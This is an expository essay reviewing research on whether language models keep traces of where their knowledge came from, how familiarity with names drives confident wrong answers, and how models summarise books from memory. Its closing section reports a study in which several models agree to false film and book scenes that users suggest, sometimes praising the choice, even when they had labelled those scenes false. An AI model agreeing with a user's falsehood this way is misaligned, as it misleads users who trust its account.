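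They then trained the model on true definitions of new aliases, without any questions. The model later answered questions about a new alias better if its definition had begun with the string that had been reliable in the first stage. The difference was small but statistically significant. When the researchers asked directly who an alias was, the model did better still on aliases whose definitions began with a string it had never seen in the first stage. This result remains unexplained.

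Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) report a similar effect in *Taken out of context*. When two sources described invented chatbots, the models learned to favour the more reliable source. The researchers showed this only when the models recalled the descriptions, not when they acted on them.

To test whether the model remembered which string came with each alias and used that when answering, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained probes on its internal activity while it processed a question about an alias. In the standard arrangement, a definition gave the string, then the alias, then the person. The probes could not identify the string, or even detect whether the training data had contained a definition of that alias. When the researchers placed the string between the alias and the person, the probes succeeded.

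The training objective plausibly explains the difference. If the string comes after the alias, the model has to predict the string from the alias, and so learns the connection. If the string comes first, the model only has to use it as context for predicting what follows. The researchers connect this with other evidence that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". In the standard arrangement, the source changed how much the model learned, but the probes found no record of which source it was. This is weak evidence that no trace exists, because a trace could take a form that a simple classifier misses.

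Timing seems to leave a clearer trace. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on six sets of questions about famous people, in sequence. They again used aliases so that earlier knowledge could not help. They then trained probes to tell from the model's activity whether an alias came from the first set or the last. The probes were right more than 90% of the time, even on aliases they had not been trained on. The researchers also trained a model that had learned two sets to state which set an alias came from, and it was right for 79.8% of the aliases held out of that training.

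This trace was fairly durable. After 30 more passes through all six sets mixed together, the probes still identified the set 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. To check whether the probes were just detecting the model's confidence or the strength of its activity, the researchers matched the sets on 13 such measures, in two groups, and most of the signal remained.

It is harder to say what the trace represents. Retraining the model on an early set moved that set to the "most recent" end, and training on one set for fifteen passes instead of five also shifted it that way. The direction in the model's activity that separated early sets from late ones also separated aliases that had appeared in training from those that had not. The signal therefore seems to combine how recently and how often a name appeared in training with whether it appeared at all.

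A further test in the same study is more relevant to books. The researchers included every person in both training stages but asked different questions about them in each, so only the individual question could reveal the stage. The probes were then right only about 60% of the time, and the signal vanished after mixed training. The lasting trace was tied to the name, with only a weak trace of the individual training example. Because a review and a monograph both contain Pell's name, telling which of them taught the model something would require the weaker trace, left by individual examples.

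### Traces in the wording

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found a trace of training order in much larger bodies of ordinary text. They wanted developers to be able to prove that someone else's model was derived from theirs. A palimpsest is a parchment on which older writing remains faintly visible under newer writing. Similarly, training on a passage raises the probability that a model gives to its wording, and later training partly reverses the increase, so passages from late in training should have slightly higher probabilities than earlier ones.

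For each passage *x*ᵢ, the developer looks up its position *t*ᵢ in the training order and calculates

$$\phi = \rho\left(\left\{\log \frac{\mu(x_i)}{\mu_0(x_i)}\right\},\ \{t_i\}\right)$$

Here *μ* is the suspect model and *μ*₀ is an unrelated model. Dividing by the unrelated model's probability corrects for passages that any model would predict well. The rank correlation *ρ* measures how similarly two lists are ordered. If the developer shuffled the training data and the suspect model is unrelated, the correlation should be close to zero.

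Kuditipudi and colleagues applied tests of this kind to more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models. In all but six cases, they found a correlation that chance would produce no more than about once in 100 million attempts. Potts (2026), who co-authored the study, notes in *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* that Pythia's developers had earlier found memorized passages spread evenly through the training order. Potts thinks the developers probably missed the effect because their strict definition of memorization ignored near misses.

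The trend appears only over many passages, because the values for single passages are too noisy to date any of them. The test also requires the text of the passages. It measures memory for wording rather than for facts, so it cannot show how the model learned that Pell blamed the clerks. There is also no evidence that a model uses such differences when it answers a question about a book.

### Prompt and weights

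Researchers have had more success with a related question, whether a model took an answer from a document in the prompt or produced it from its weights. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the model's internal activity differs between the two cases, and that the difference grows in the middle and upper layers. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) describes another way to detect reliance on memory, tested mainly on 128-token passages from Wikipedia. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) instead studies models' own statements about where an answer came from.

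These methods detect activity in the model while it answers, which a document in the prompt can influence. To answer a closed-book question about Pell, the model uses its weights whether it trained on the monograph or only on its reviews, so the result "weights" is correct in both cases.

*Memory Traces* (2024) applies the source-monitoring theory of human memory to language models. It concludes from early evidence that models keep little information about where they learned what they know. The paper presents this as a framework for further work, so it is more a reason to doubt that the weights keep such a record than a measurement of whether they do.

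### Why a date or a tag is not enough

Even if a probe could detect that a model was exposed to *Harbour Dues at Wexmouth* late in training, this would not show whether the source was the monograph or a review. The timing might be a rough clue if the developer trained the model on books and web pages at separate times. But books also contain reviews, bibliographies and chapters about other books, any of which could be mistaken for the monograph. The timing would give no clue if the developer shuffled all the training data together, which Kuditipudi and colleagues describe as common practice.

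The amount of exposure could mislead a probe in the opposite direction. Forty reviews would repeat the book's title far more often than a single scan of the book, so a signal that grows with repetition would be stronger in a model trained only on the reviews than in one trained on the book.

The reliability experiment has a different limitation. Its random strings marked which definitions were reliable, and a model could learn to favour reliable documents without learning to distinguish books from writing about them, since a reliable review can be more useful for prediction than a book full of errors.

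None of these studies compared models trained on a complete source text with models trained only on descriptions of it, and no published experiment appears to have tested whether the weights record that difference. The evidence so far supports only the claim that traces of origin can form, and that the ones researchers have found depend heavily on repetition, timing and word position.

### A matched experiment

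A direct test would need books that no model has been trained on. Researchers could have a language model write 1,000 short monographs by invented authors about invented places, with 20 checkable facts in each. The training data would include the complete text of half the books, and only reviews, summaries and citations of the other half. A further set of books would stay out of training altogether, because the experiments with invented events showed that models can improve on questions about documents that were not in their training data.

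The two halves would have to match in everything except the kind of text. Each fact, author's name and title would appear equally often in both halves, and each fact would have equally many wordings. The monographs would therefore mention their own titles about as often as reviews do, which is slightly odd for a monograph. The researchers would also match the number of tokens and shuffle all the documents into ordinary web text, so that a document's position in training would not indicate which half it came from.

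The researchers would then train a second copy of the model with the halves swapped, so that each book appeared in full in one model's training data and only through descriptions in the other's. If a title such as *Salt and Credit in Orrin* sounded like a book that people discuss, both models would show the same bias, and the researchers could subtract it.

The test prompts would contain only an author, a title and a neutral question. The researchers would train probes on 600 of the titles and test them on the remaining 400, half from each group. With 400 titles, guessing would usually score between 45% and 55%, so a true accuracy of 60% would be easy to distinguish from guessing. If the probes succeeded, the researchers could fine-tune the model on some titles to state which kind of exposure it had to each, then test it on others, as in *Fresh in memory*.

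A successful probe might still be detecting style. Reviewers write "Pell argues that trade held steady", while Pell writes "Trade held steady", so a model could associate a title with the reviewer's phrasing without storing anything more general about its source. To check, the researchers could write some source texts in the style of reviews, with phrases like "the author argues", and some descriptions as bare study notes. If a probe trained on the normal texts relied on style, it would fail on these or give reversed answers.

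The number of exposures should also vary within each group, from a single copy or description to perhaps fifty. If the probe labelled heavily described books as books whose full text was in the training data, it would be detecting familiarity.

Given the results on training order, the probe could plausibly have some success, especially soon after training. But the signal for individual examples fades quickly, so it would probably be weak in a model trained on a large shuffled corpus. If the probe found nothing, a more complex one still might, and a positive result from a small fine-tuned model would need to be repeated in a model trained from scratch. The researchers should also include some titles with both the full text and many reviews in the training data. Most famous books fit this description, and a usable record would have to show that their full text was present even when the model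 had learned most of what it knew about them from commentary.

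## How familiarity with a title becomes a confident answer about its content

Even without a record of where it learned something, a model could avoid misdescribing a book by declining to answer when it has too little information. Chat models do decline some questions, and whether they decline seems to depend partly on a familiarity signal, internal activity that marks a name or title as known. This signal can be strong even when the model has learned little else about the person or book.

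### Declining by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by tracing its features, which are patterns of internal activity that tend to accompany a recognizable kind of input or output. For a given answer, they graphed which features had strengthened or weakened which others, then tested those links by turning features up or down and observing how the answer changed.

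The researchers began with an unknown name, Michael Batkin. Without chat formatting, the model continued the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with pickleball. Next-token prediction rewards such guesses because the name of a sport usually follows those words. When the researchers asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, the model answered, with an apology, that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. After the initial training, developers train chat models to respond this way.

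In the graph for the apology, features related to sport pushed the model towards naming a sport, while a group of "can't answer" features pushed it towards declining. Other features switch on this second group in almost any chat, so the model is inclined to decline by default. The unfamiliar name activated a group of "unknown name" features, which strengthened this inclination.

When the question was about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activated "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model replied "Basketball". Turning up the "known" features in the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Turning down the "known answer" features in the Jordan question sometimes produced replies such as "Hypothetical" instead of "Basketball".

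A model's tendency to decline a question does not depend only on what it knows. Another article on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a model playing a preschool child. The role strengthened the model's "I don't know" features, even though the model could normally answer the question.

### The Karpathy example

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It answered with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in Karpathy's field that he did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the model answered that it could not confidently name one.

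On the Batson question, the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features were active, and none of the "known answer" features were. When the researchers turned up the "known answer" features, the "can't answer" features weakened and the model made up an answer. The effect grew as they turned the "known answer" features up further.

For the Karpathy question, several of the "known" features were already active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them strongly, the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features became more active, and the model eventually declined to answer.

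The most likely explanation is that the model recognized Karpathy's name, which suppressed its tendency to decline even though it could not name one of his papers. It then guessed the ImageNet paper because it associated Karpathy with deep learning, and that paper is among the best known in the field.

Lindsey and colleagues put this forward tentatively, and some of their results fit it poorly. Turning up the "unknown name" features in the Jordan question was not enough to make the model decline. Most of the interventions that worked had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, which suggests the researchers had found only part of the mechanism. The experiment also does not show whether the model had stored the title of a real Karpathy paper and failed to recall it.

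### Entity recognition in open models

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had earlier used sparse autoencoders to find similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. These entries often correspond to things a person can recognize. Each entry is a direction in the model's activity, so researchers can add more of it while the model runs and see what changes.

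The researchers took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and asked the models to complete statements about them. They labelled a name "known" if the model got at least two attributes right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong, and discarded everything in between. Then they recorded which dictionary entries were active at the last token of each name. For each entry *j*, they calculated

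$$s_j = \min_t \left( f^{\text{known}}_{j,t} - f^{\text{unknown}}_{j,t} \right)$$

where *f* is the share of names of type *t* for which the entry was active. Taking the minimum over the four types favours entries that work for all of them, rather than one that recognizes only basketball players. Reversing the subtraction finds entries that mark unknown names.

The best "known" entry in the smaller Gemma model was active on *12 Angry Men*, while the best "unknown" entry was active on *20 Angry Men*, which is not a real film. The "unknown" entries were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

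Steering means adding more of a direction to a model's activity. Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version of the smaller model while asking it 100 questions about unknown names. The model declined almost every question when they added the "unknown" direction. Adding the "known" direction made it decline slightly less often, and removing the "unknown" direction from its weights made it decline much less often. In one example, the model declined a question about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player, but invented an answer once the researchers added the "known" direction. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

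Steering also changed how the model looked up facts. Some attention heads carry information about a name to the point where the model produces its answer. They draw less information from unknown names than from known ones, and adding the "unknown" direction made them draw less even from a known name. The signal may therefore affect what the model can recall as well as whether it answers.

The sparse autoencoders were trained on the models before chat training, yet the directions they found controlled whether the chat versions declined to answer. Chat training apparently reused a distinction already present in the earlier models. If so, how familiar a book's title is to a model depends mainly on how often and in what settings the title appeared in the original training data.

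These experiments cannot fully separate recognizing a name from knowing facts about what it refers to, because the researchers chose names for which the two occurred together. Separating them requires names that a model recognizes but has the facts wrong about.

### Familiar names, wrong facts

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, looked for such cases in Bielik, a family of Polish language models. The test on athletes used 42 famous names, 42 obscure real ones and 42 invented ones. Brzezinka trained probes to separate the famous names from the invented ones using the model's activity before it began to answer. Another AI model graded five answers about each famous athlete, and the model's knowledge of an athlete counted as fully correct only if all five passed. Under the lenient grading, an answer could pass despite omissions or being cut short by a length limit,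 but not if it invented significant achievements.

| Model size (parameters) | Probe score, famous against invented | Fully correct, strict grading | Fully correct, lenient grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.991 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 1.000 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 0.990 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 0.997 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The probe score is the chance that the probe ranks a famous name and an invented one, each chosen at random, in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5. Even with the smallest model, the probe could separate the two groups almost perfectly from the model's activity, yet that model was rarely reliable about the famous athletes. The smaller models mostly identified athletes correctly but then invented achievements for them, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. Within the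 famous group, neither the probes nor simpler measures of activity could consistently separate the athletes a model got right from those it got wrong.

Famous and invented names are easy to tell apart, so the near-perfect scores do not rule out smaller differences in familiarity between the small and large models. The experiment also had only one author and tested only one family of models. Still, it is the most direct evidence here that a model can recognize a name long before it can reliably state facts about it.

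The Bielik models also hardly ever declined to answer. In 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes, Brzezinka counted two refusals and one hedged reply. An internal difference between familiar and unfamiliar names is evidently not enough to make a model decline. Commercial and open models may vary in how often they decline. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) describes one group of models that often answered "unknown" to questions about little-known names, and another that always produced a confident biography.

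### From names to titles

None of these studies tested whether a model that recognizes a book's title also knows what the book says, so applying their findings to texts is an inference. Ferrando and colleagues came closest by including films and songs, but they tested attributes from a database rather than plots or lyrics. By a similar standard, a model would count as knowing a book if it could give the author and year of publication.

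A model could pass that test for the monograph *Harbour Dues at Wexmouth* after seeing only bare citations. If two hundred footnotes cite it, each one repeats Pell's name, the title and the year, and a model trained on them would probably learn all three, even if none of them mentioned the clerks who stopped recording ships.

When a user asks what Pell argues, the title could activate the "known" features and suppress the model's tendency to decline. The model then has to construct Pell's argument from only the words of the title, the topics of the pages that cited the book, and general knowledge of port histories. It may well guess from the title that Pell describes a port in decline. The reply can still sound like a competent summary, because the model has learned how historians write from thousands of other books.

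The signal is a poor guide here because it responds largely to the title, which is the same in every question about the book. The model might be able to answer a question about the year of publication but not one about the thesis. The "known answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku might have been more specific to the question, but in the Karpathy example some of them were active even though the model did not have the answer.

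If this account is right, a model that usually declines questions about unfamiliar names should be most misleading about books that other works often cite but seldom describe. It would probably decline to discuss a book its training data never mentioned and get the thesis of a widely reviewed book right. A model that never declines should instead make more errors the rarer the book is. *PhantomBench* (2026) calls it well established that models fabricate more about rarer concepts, and reports that models treat nonexistent concepts much like rare ones.

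Researchers could test this by training models on bare citations and summaries of invented books, varying the number of each separately. If this explanation is right, adding only citations would make a model less likely to decline questions about the books' contents, but its answers would be no more accurate.

### Three causes of a wrong answer

A model that gives the wrong thesis for Pell's monograph may never have stored the right one, may have stored it but failed to recall it, or may have substituted a claim from a related text. The answer can read the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ.

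Calderon and colleagues ran experiments that help distinguish facts a model never stored from facts it stored but cannot recall. They found that leading models had stored nearly all of 2,150 Wikipedia facts but often could not recall them. They asked each question eight times and required more than half of the gradable answers to be correct. They chose facts that a model could not easily guess from the preceding text, so completing the passage was reasonable evidence that the model had stored the fact.

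Model size mainly affected how many facts were stored. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model neither stored nor knew fell from 85% at one billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. As the models grew, more of the remaining errors came from failures of recall. These failures affected at most 33% of facts when the models could reason first and at most 40% when they could not.

Reasoning before answering helped most with obscure subjects. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20.1 percentage points, from 63.3%, for the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages, and by 11.3 points, from 84.6%, for the most-visited fifth. Reasoning rarely helped with facts that a model had not stored.

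Recall also depended on how a question was asked. GPT-5 answered 82.9% of questions that followed the order of the original text, but only 74% of those that reversed it. The reversed questions were generally no harder when the models could choose from several options, so a model that cannot name the historian who blamed the clerks might still pick Pell from a list. This suggests a rough check for a book. If a model gives the wrong thesis when asked openly but reliably picks the right one from several plausible alternatives, it has probably stored at least part of that thesis.

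The high storage rates for facts from Wikipedia don't show that models also store the contents of scholarly books. Developers are likely to include a source as prominent as Wikipedia in training data, and many other documents repeat its facts. If Pell's monograph appears in the training data only as citations, a model can't recall its thesis, so longer reasoning can at best produce a more careful guess.

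Substitution is harder to detect because the model uses something it has learned. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago. The name and the city often occur together in training data, and the same association produces a correct answer to where Obama studied.

In one study, researchers had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 short factual statements, then blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the answer. They classed a wrong answer as "associated", meaning that the model had relied on the name, if blocking changed the model's prediction more than it did for the average correct answer. They called the other errors "unassociated".

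For Llama 3, almost all errors about the least popular subjects were unassociated, while about 29% of errors about the most popular subjects were associated. A probe on the model's activity separated correct answers from unassociated errors with a score of 0.93, but from associated errors with a score of only 0.69. The researchers concluded that the activity mainly reflects whether the model is recalling something it has learned, rather than whether the answer is true.

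Training the model to decline ran into the same difficulty. After training on 1,000 unassociated errors, Llama 3 declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but also 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. After training on 1,000 associated errors, it declined only 33% of new questions of that kind.

A model that attributes later historians' fraud theory to Pell is probably making an error of association, because its training data often put Pell's name next to the theory. ChatGPT may have made the same kind of error when it answered "Aragorn" to a question about a character in *The Silmarillion*. Teaching the model to decline questions about unfamiliar books would do little to prevent either error.

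*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on questions with a right and a wrong scientist as candidates. The models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, so fame alone does not explain these substitutions. In one GPT setting, the error rate was 8.20% in those cases and 13.52% in the others. The study attributes the errors to links between a particular person and an institution, award or field. By analogy, a model would be more likely to confuse Pell's monograph with another book on customs records than with a more famous history on a different subject.

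A model's internal activity may show some sign of a substitution. *HalluSAE* (2026) links certain sparse-autoencoder features to errors in which a model replaces one name with another, and different features to wrong numbers. But Cheang and colleagues' results suggest that a general detector of wrong answers would miss many substitutions.

### Familiarity and the stability of judgements

Familiarity also affects how firmly a model holds to a correct judgement. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) asked 21 open models whether true statements about city locations, medical treatments and word meanings were true, false or neither. They then asked again after placing 100 other statements of the same kind at the start of the prompt.

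Some of these added statements came from fiction, such as one placing the cartoon town of Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean. Others used newly invented names, such as a city called Norminsk in a place called Jamoates. The researchers counted how often a model stopped accepting a true statement it had accepted before.

For city locations, the median rate was 51% or 53% after invented statements, depending on how the researchers generated them. It was 27% after statements from fiction, and 17% when those statements were all true within their stories. The pattern was similar for word meanings, with 49% or 67% after invented statements and 34% and 29% after fictional ones. The difference was less clear for medical treatments.

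The researchers also trained probes to recognize true statements and changed which statements the probes treated as true during training. The probes' judgements changed far less, by under 8% in every subject. The instability therefore seems to come mostly from how the models use the text they are given.

The researchers could not inspect the training data, so they inferred familiarity from whether a statement came from well-known fiction, and checked this against the models' token probabilities. They gave the invented names letter patterns similar to those of real or fictional names, which makes odd spelling a less likely explanation. But a hundred sentences about meaningless places might also lead a model to choose "neither" for everything, and the researchers would count that as abandoning a true statement.

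The study varied the familiarity of the surrounding statements, so it does not show that models hold familiar falsehoods more firmly. An exploratory analysis is more relevant to little-known books. In 15 of the 21 models, the true statements the model abandoned included a cluster about rare or obscure concepts. If this carries over to books, a model might describe Pell's thesis correctly in one conversation and abandon that description in another because of unrelated text in the prompt. A model can also repeat a substitution consistently, so getting the same answer twice would not show that it was right.

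### Limits of the evidence

Researchers have examined these mechanisms in only a few models. Lindsey and colleagues studied a handful of prompts in one commercial model. Ferrando and colleagues, like Brzezinka, looked for a familiarity signal in open models with at most 11 billion parameters. Calderon and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3 only through their answers, which cannot show whether a similar signal operates inside them.

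The prompts were also much simpler than most questions about books, usually requiring one fact about one name, in a word or a sentence. A user might ask for a chapter-by-chapter summary, and a model could have learned the book's thesis but nothing about chapter 3. The graph of the Batkin apology covered only the first token, so it provides little evidence about whether a model can detect, halfway through a long answer, that it lacks the knowledge to continue.

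Steering experiments show that a large change along a direction in a model's activations can make the model answer or decline, but not how much that direction contributes when a user asks an ordinary question. A model that reasons at length or searches for the book before answering might also catch a mistake that the familiarity signal failed to prevent, but these experiments did not test that.

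## What models say about books from memory

A plot summary needs dozens of connected facts, so it offers many more clues to where a model's knowledge came from than an answer about one name does. Four studies have asked models about famous books or films without supplying the text. None was designed to separate training on a book from training on writing about it, so their evidence on that question is indirect.

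### Memory against the full text

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, studied 25 widely known public-domain books, from the *Iliad* to *Mrs. Dalloway*. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote five detailed plot summaries of every book from its title and author alone, and five more with the complete text in the prompt. The same two models then judged the summaries for completeness, comparing each of the five written from memory with each of the five written from the text. Each of these 25 comparisons scored 1 if the summary from memory was more complete, −1 if the summary from the text was, and 0 for a tie, so a book's total could range from −25 to 25.

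The average total was negative for both writers, under both judges and at both levels of randomness tested. Many books scored below −20. This is expected because a model working from memory can include only what it recalls, while a model with the text has every minor character and episode available. The scoring also rewarded detail, and an invented episode could count as extra information because the judges compared the summaries for completeness without checking them against the book.

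The prompt that included the full text omitted the title and author and instructed the model not to use anything it already knew. But a model would probably recognize *Hamlet* anyway, so the study in effect compared memory alone with memory plus the text.

Four books were exceptions. For *Hamlet* and *The Divine Comedy*, Gemini's summaries from memory won by 19 to 25 points, but when GPT-4.1 wrote the summaries, the totals were between −3 and −25. Summaries from memory also won most of the tests on *Ulysses*, though the results varied a lot with the level of randomness. *The Count of Monte Cristo* scored above 20 for some combinations of writer and judge.

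Abundant commentary could explain some of this. A study guide to *Ulysses* explains in plain words what happens in each chapter, which a reader of the novel has to work out. Yang and colleagues found that a model answered more questions after training on commentary than after training on the texts, which supports this explanation. But all 25 books have a great deal of commentary, and most of them followed the usual pattern. Commentary also can't easily explain why Gemini did better from memory and GPT-4.1 did worse from memory on the same play, unless the two models' training data differed greatly.

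The totals only compare two summaries, so the one written from memory can rate higher because the one written from the text was poor. This seems to have happened with *The Divine Comedy*. When Fu and colleagues read some of the summaries themselves, they found that Gemini's were sometimes incomplete, although the model had not run out of output tokens. They suggest that Gemini tends to summarize a text chapter by chapter, and the poem has many chapters. Length may have hurt the summary of *The Count of Monte Cristo* written from the text, since the book takes up close to 600,000 tokens and models often neglect the middle of a long prompt.

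Neither explanation fits *Hamlet*, because it is short. Fu and colleagues think drama and verse may be harder to summarize, but the set also included Ibsen's play *A Doll's House* and the *Iliad*, which were not among the four. Each summary would have to be scored separately against a reliable reference to find out whether the summaries from memory were unusually good for these books or the summaries from reading were unusually bad.

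### Which parts of a novel a model recalls

*Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) examines which chapters of a novel a summary covers. Nine models summarized 150 public-domain novels, either from the full text or from the title and author alone, with and without Wikipedia's guidelines for plot summaries. Another model, GPT-OSS 120B, then matched each sentence in these summaries, and in Wikipedia's own, to the chapters whose events it described. The table gives averages for the prompts without guidelines. Position runs from 0 at the start of a novel to 1 at the end.

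| Summaries | Length in tokens | Chapters left out | Sentences matching no chapter | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 990 | 22% | 9% | 0.54 |
| Models with the text | 763 | 27% | 5% | 0.57 |
| Models with title and author only | 477 | 42% | 23% | 0.53 |

Without the text, the models wrote less, skipped more chapters and produced far more sentences that fitted nothing in the novel. Some of these mismatches are the matching model's own mistakes, since it scored only 80 out of 100 against human annotations of four novels. But it processed all three kinds of summary, so its mistakes are unlikely to explain such a large difference. The averages also combine very different models. Across all four prompts, 27% of the sentences from Qwen 3.5 9B matched no chapter, compared with 5% from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

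Wikipedia's summaries cover the novels fairly evenly. When given the text in the prompt, most models concentrated on the ending, and larger models did so more. When given only the title, the models covered the novels more patchily but leaned less towards the end, which is closer to what Wikipedia's summaries do. Perhaps the models had learned these plots partly from summaries that people wrote. However, the title-only summaries followed the order of events less closely than either Wikipedia's summaries or those written with the text, which would be surprising if the models had simply absorbed a good summary.

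The title-only summaries shared little wording with Wikipedia's. On a standard measure of shared word sequences, which runs from 0 to 100, they scored 3.6 against Wikipedia's summaries, and the summaries written from the text scored 4.2. Human summaries of unrelated novels scored 1.2 against one another. This makes recitation unlikely, but a model could still have learned a plot from Wikipedia and put it in its own words.

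Hicke and colleagues also found a possible reason why reading can fail with long books. They measured attention in Qwen 3.5 9B, meaning how much the model draws on each part of the prompt as it writes. In at least 86% of cases for *Carmilla*, which they divided into 17 chapters, the model drew most on a chapter that its sentence described. For *Rookwood*, with 51 chapters, it did so in only 25% to 33% of cases. The test covered one small model and four novels, but a similar weakness in Gemini or GPT-4.1 would help explain the result for *The Count of Monte Cristo*.

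### Borrowed characters and borrowed phrasing

Models also made mistakes about *Carmilla*, an 1872 vampire story by Sheridan Le Fanu, by adding names from other fiction. Given only the title, GLM 4, a model with 9 billion parameters, gave the heroine an aunt called Mrs. Grose and a friend called Miles, two characters from Henry James's *The Turn of the Screw*. When also given Wikipedia's guidelines, it added Walter Hartright from Wilkie Collins's *The Woman in White* and a family called Westenra from *Dracula*. Qwen 3.5 27B set the story at Blackwater Park, a house in *The Woman in White*.

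Cheang and colleagues studied substitutions of this kind. The models had evidently associated *Carmilla* with other Victorian fiction, and they could have learned to do so from the story, from essays about Gothic novels, or from both. The borrowed names disappeared when the prompt included the text, but other errors remained. For example, GLM 4 wrote that the General, whose niece the vampire kills, had once been the vampire's lover.

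Gemini 3.1 Pro's title-only summaries are much better, which makes them more revealing. They closely match Wikipedia's account, even in which details they include. Wikipedia gives three examples of Carmilla's odd behaviour: she never joins the household's prayers, sleeps much of the day and seems to sleepwalk. Both title-only summaries mention the same three. When Gemini had the text, it again mentioned her late rising but not the sleepwalking, and added details such as her languor and her locked bedroom door. This suggests that, without the text, the model relied on something like Wikipedia's summary, though the comparison covers only four summaries of one book.

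The evidence for one possible inherited error is less convincing. In the novel, the General tells Laura that Carmilla, Millarca and Mircalla are the same person, but the remark that the names are anagrams comes later, in Laura's closing account. Wikipedia credits the General with both, as does one of the summaries Gemini wrote from the title alone. Gemini may have borrowed the error, but Qwen 3.5 27B also had the General spot the anagram, even with the full text in its prompt, so anyone condensing the story could make the mistake independently.

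### The television series and the judge

*Evaluating book summaries from internal knowledge in Large Language Models* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025) tested six models by having each summarize fifty well-known books from memory five times. The same models then scored the summaries from 1 to 10 by comparing them with human-written ones from SparkNotes, a study guide publisher. Most books averaged between 6 and 7, and *Pride and Prejudice* scored highest at 7.46. Gemini 2.0's summaries averaged 7.9, while those from the two weakest models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, averaged 5.9.

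Summaries of Philip K. Dick's *The Man in the High Castle* received some nearly perfect scores and some close to the minimum. Coronado-Blázquez says that a small version of DeepSeek-R1 was "clearly using" Amazon's television series, despite an instruction to ignore adaptations. As evidence, the paper prints Llama 3.1 8B's evaluation of the summary, but not the summary itself.

Llama's summary featured an amateur scientist called "Franklod Farnsworth" who invents a time machine. This matches neither the novel nor the series. Characters in the series travel between parallel worlds, so confusion with the series may have contributed to the error.

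Llama's verdict is unreliable. It refers to a character called "Frank Childan", apparently combining the novel's Robert Childan and Frank Frink. It also criticizes the summary for leaving out the film *The Grasshopper Lies Heavy*, which is a banned book in Dick's novel and a set of films in the television series. Llama was instructed to compare the two summaries and ignore anything else it knew, but it seems to have taken this detail from the series. Coronado-Blázquez also found that Llama sometimes gave very low scores on the grounds that a summary was copied from Wikipedia, when a check found no copying. The example is therefore better evidence that Llama, as the judge, borrowed from an adaptation than that the model that wrote the summary did.

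Using SparkNotes as the reference creates another difficulty, because a model that had learned a book entirely from study guides could score very well, while one that recalled an episode missing from SparkNotes might get no credit for it. High scores therefore show that a model knows what study guides cover, but not whether it learned this from the novel.

Many wrong answers also have no recognizable source. According to Gemini 2.0's evaluation, Llama's summary of *Brave New World* made Linda the mother of Bernard, but her son in the novel is John. A model could confuse the characters this way after training on the novel, a study guide, or both.

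### Scenes that do not exist

A model can also describe something false because the user has suggested it. In *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025) tested this with a method called HAUNT on 1,000 popular films and the 1,000 most downloaded novels on Project Gutenberg, a free online library. For each title, a model wrote two true statements and two false ones. In a separate step, it labelled each statement true or false, or answered that it did not know. A user then told the model that the scenes in the two false statements were their favourites.

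The false statements were often plausible. GPT-5, for example, wrote that Gulliver marries a Lilliputian noblewoman. The researchers also ran a simpler test on films, in which the user asked about "the scene with the Hitler reference" and, if necessary, asked again. The table gives the results for films.

| Model | Labelled its own statements correctly | Accepted its own false scenes | Confirmed a Hitler reference after up to two prompts |
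|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 91.7% | 64.6% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 58.7% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5 | 98.9% | 13.3% | 67.9% |
| Grok 4 | 97.1% | 11.2% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 93.4% | Very few | 9.2% |

DeepSeek and Gemini usually accepted false scenes when the user brought them up, even though each could identify its own false statements when asked directly. Most of the false scenes each model accepted were ones it had invented itself and later labelled as false. Gemini often praised the user's choice of scene as well. Claude labelled its statements slightly less accurately than Gemini but almost never accepted a false scene, so the difference between them probably depends more on how readily each model agrees with users than on its knowledge of the books.

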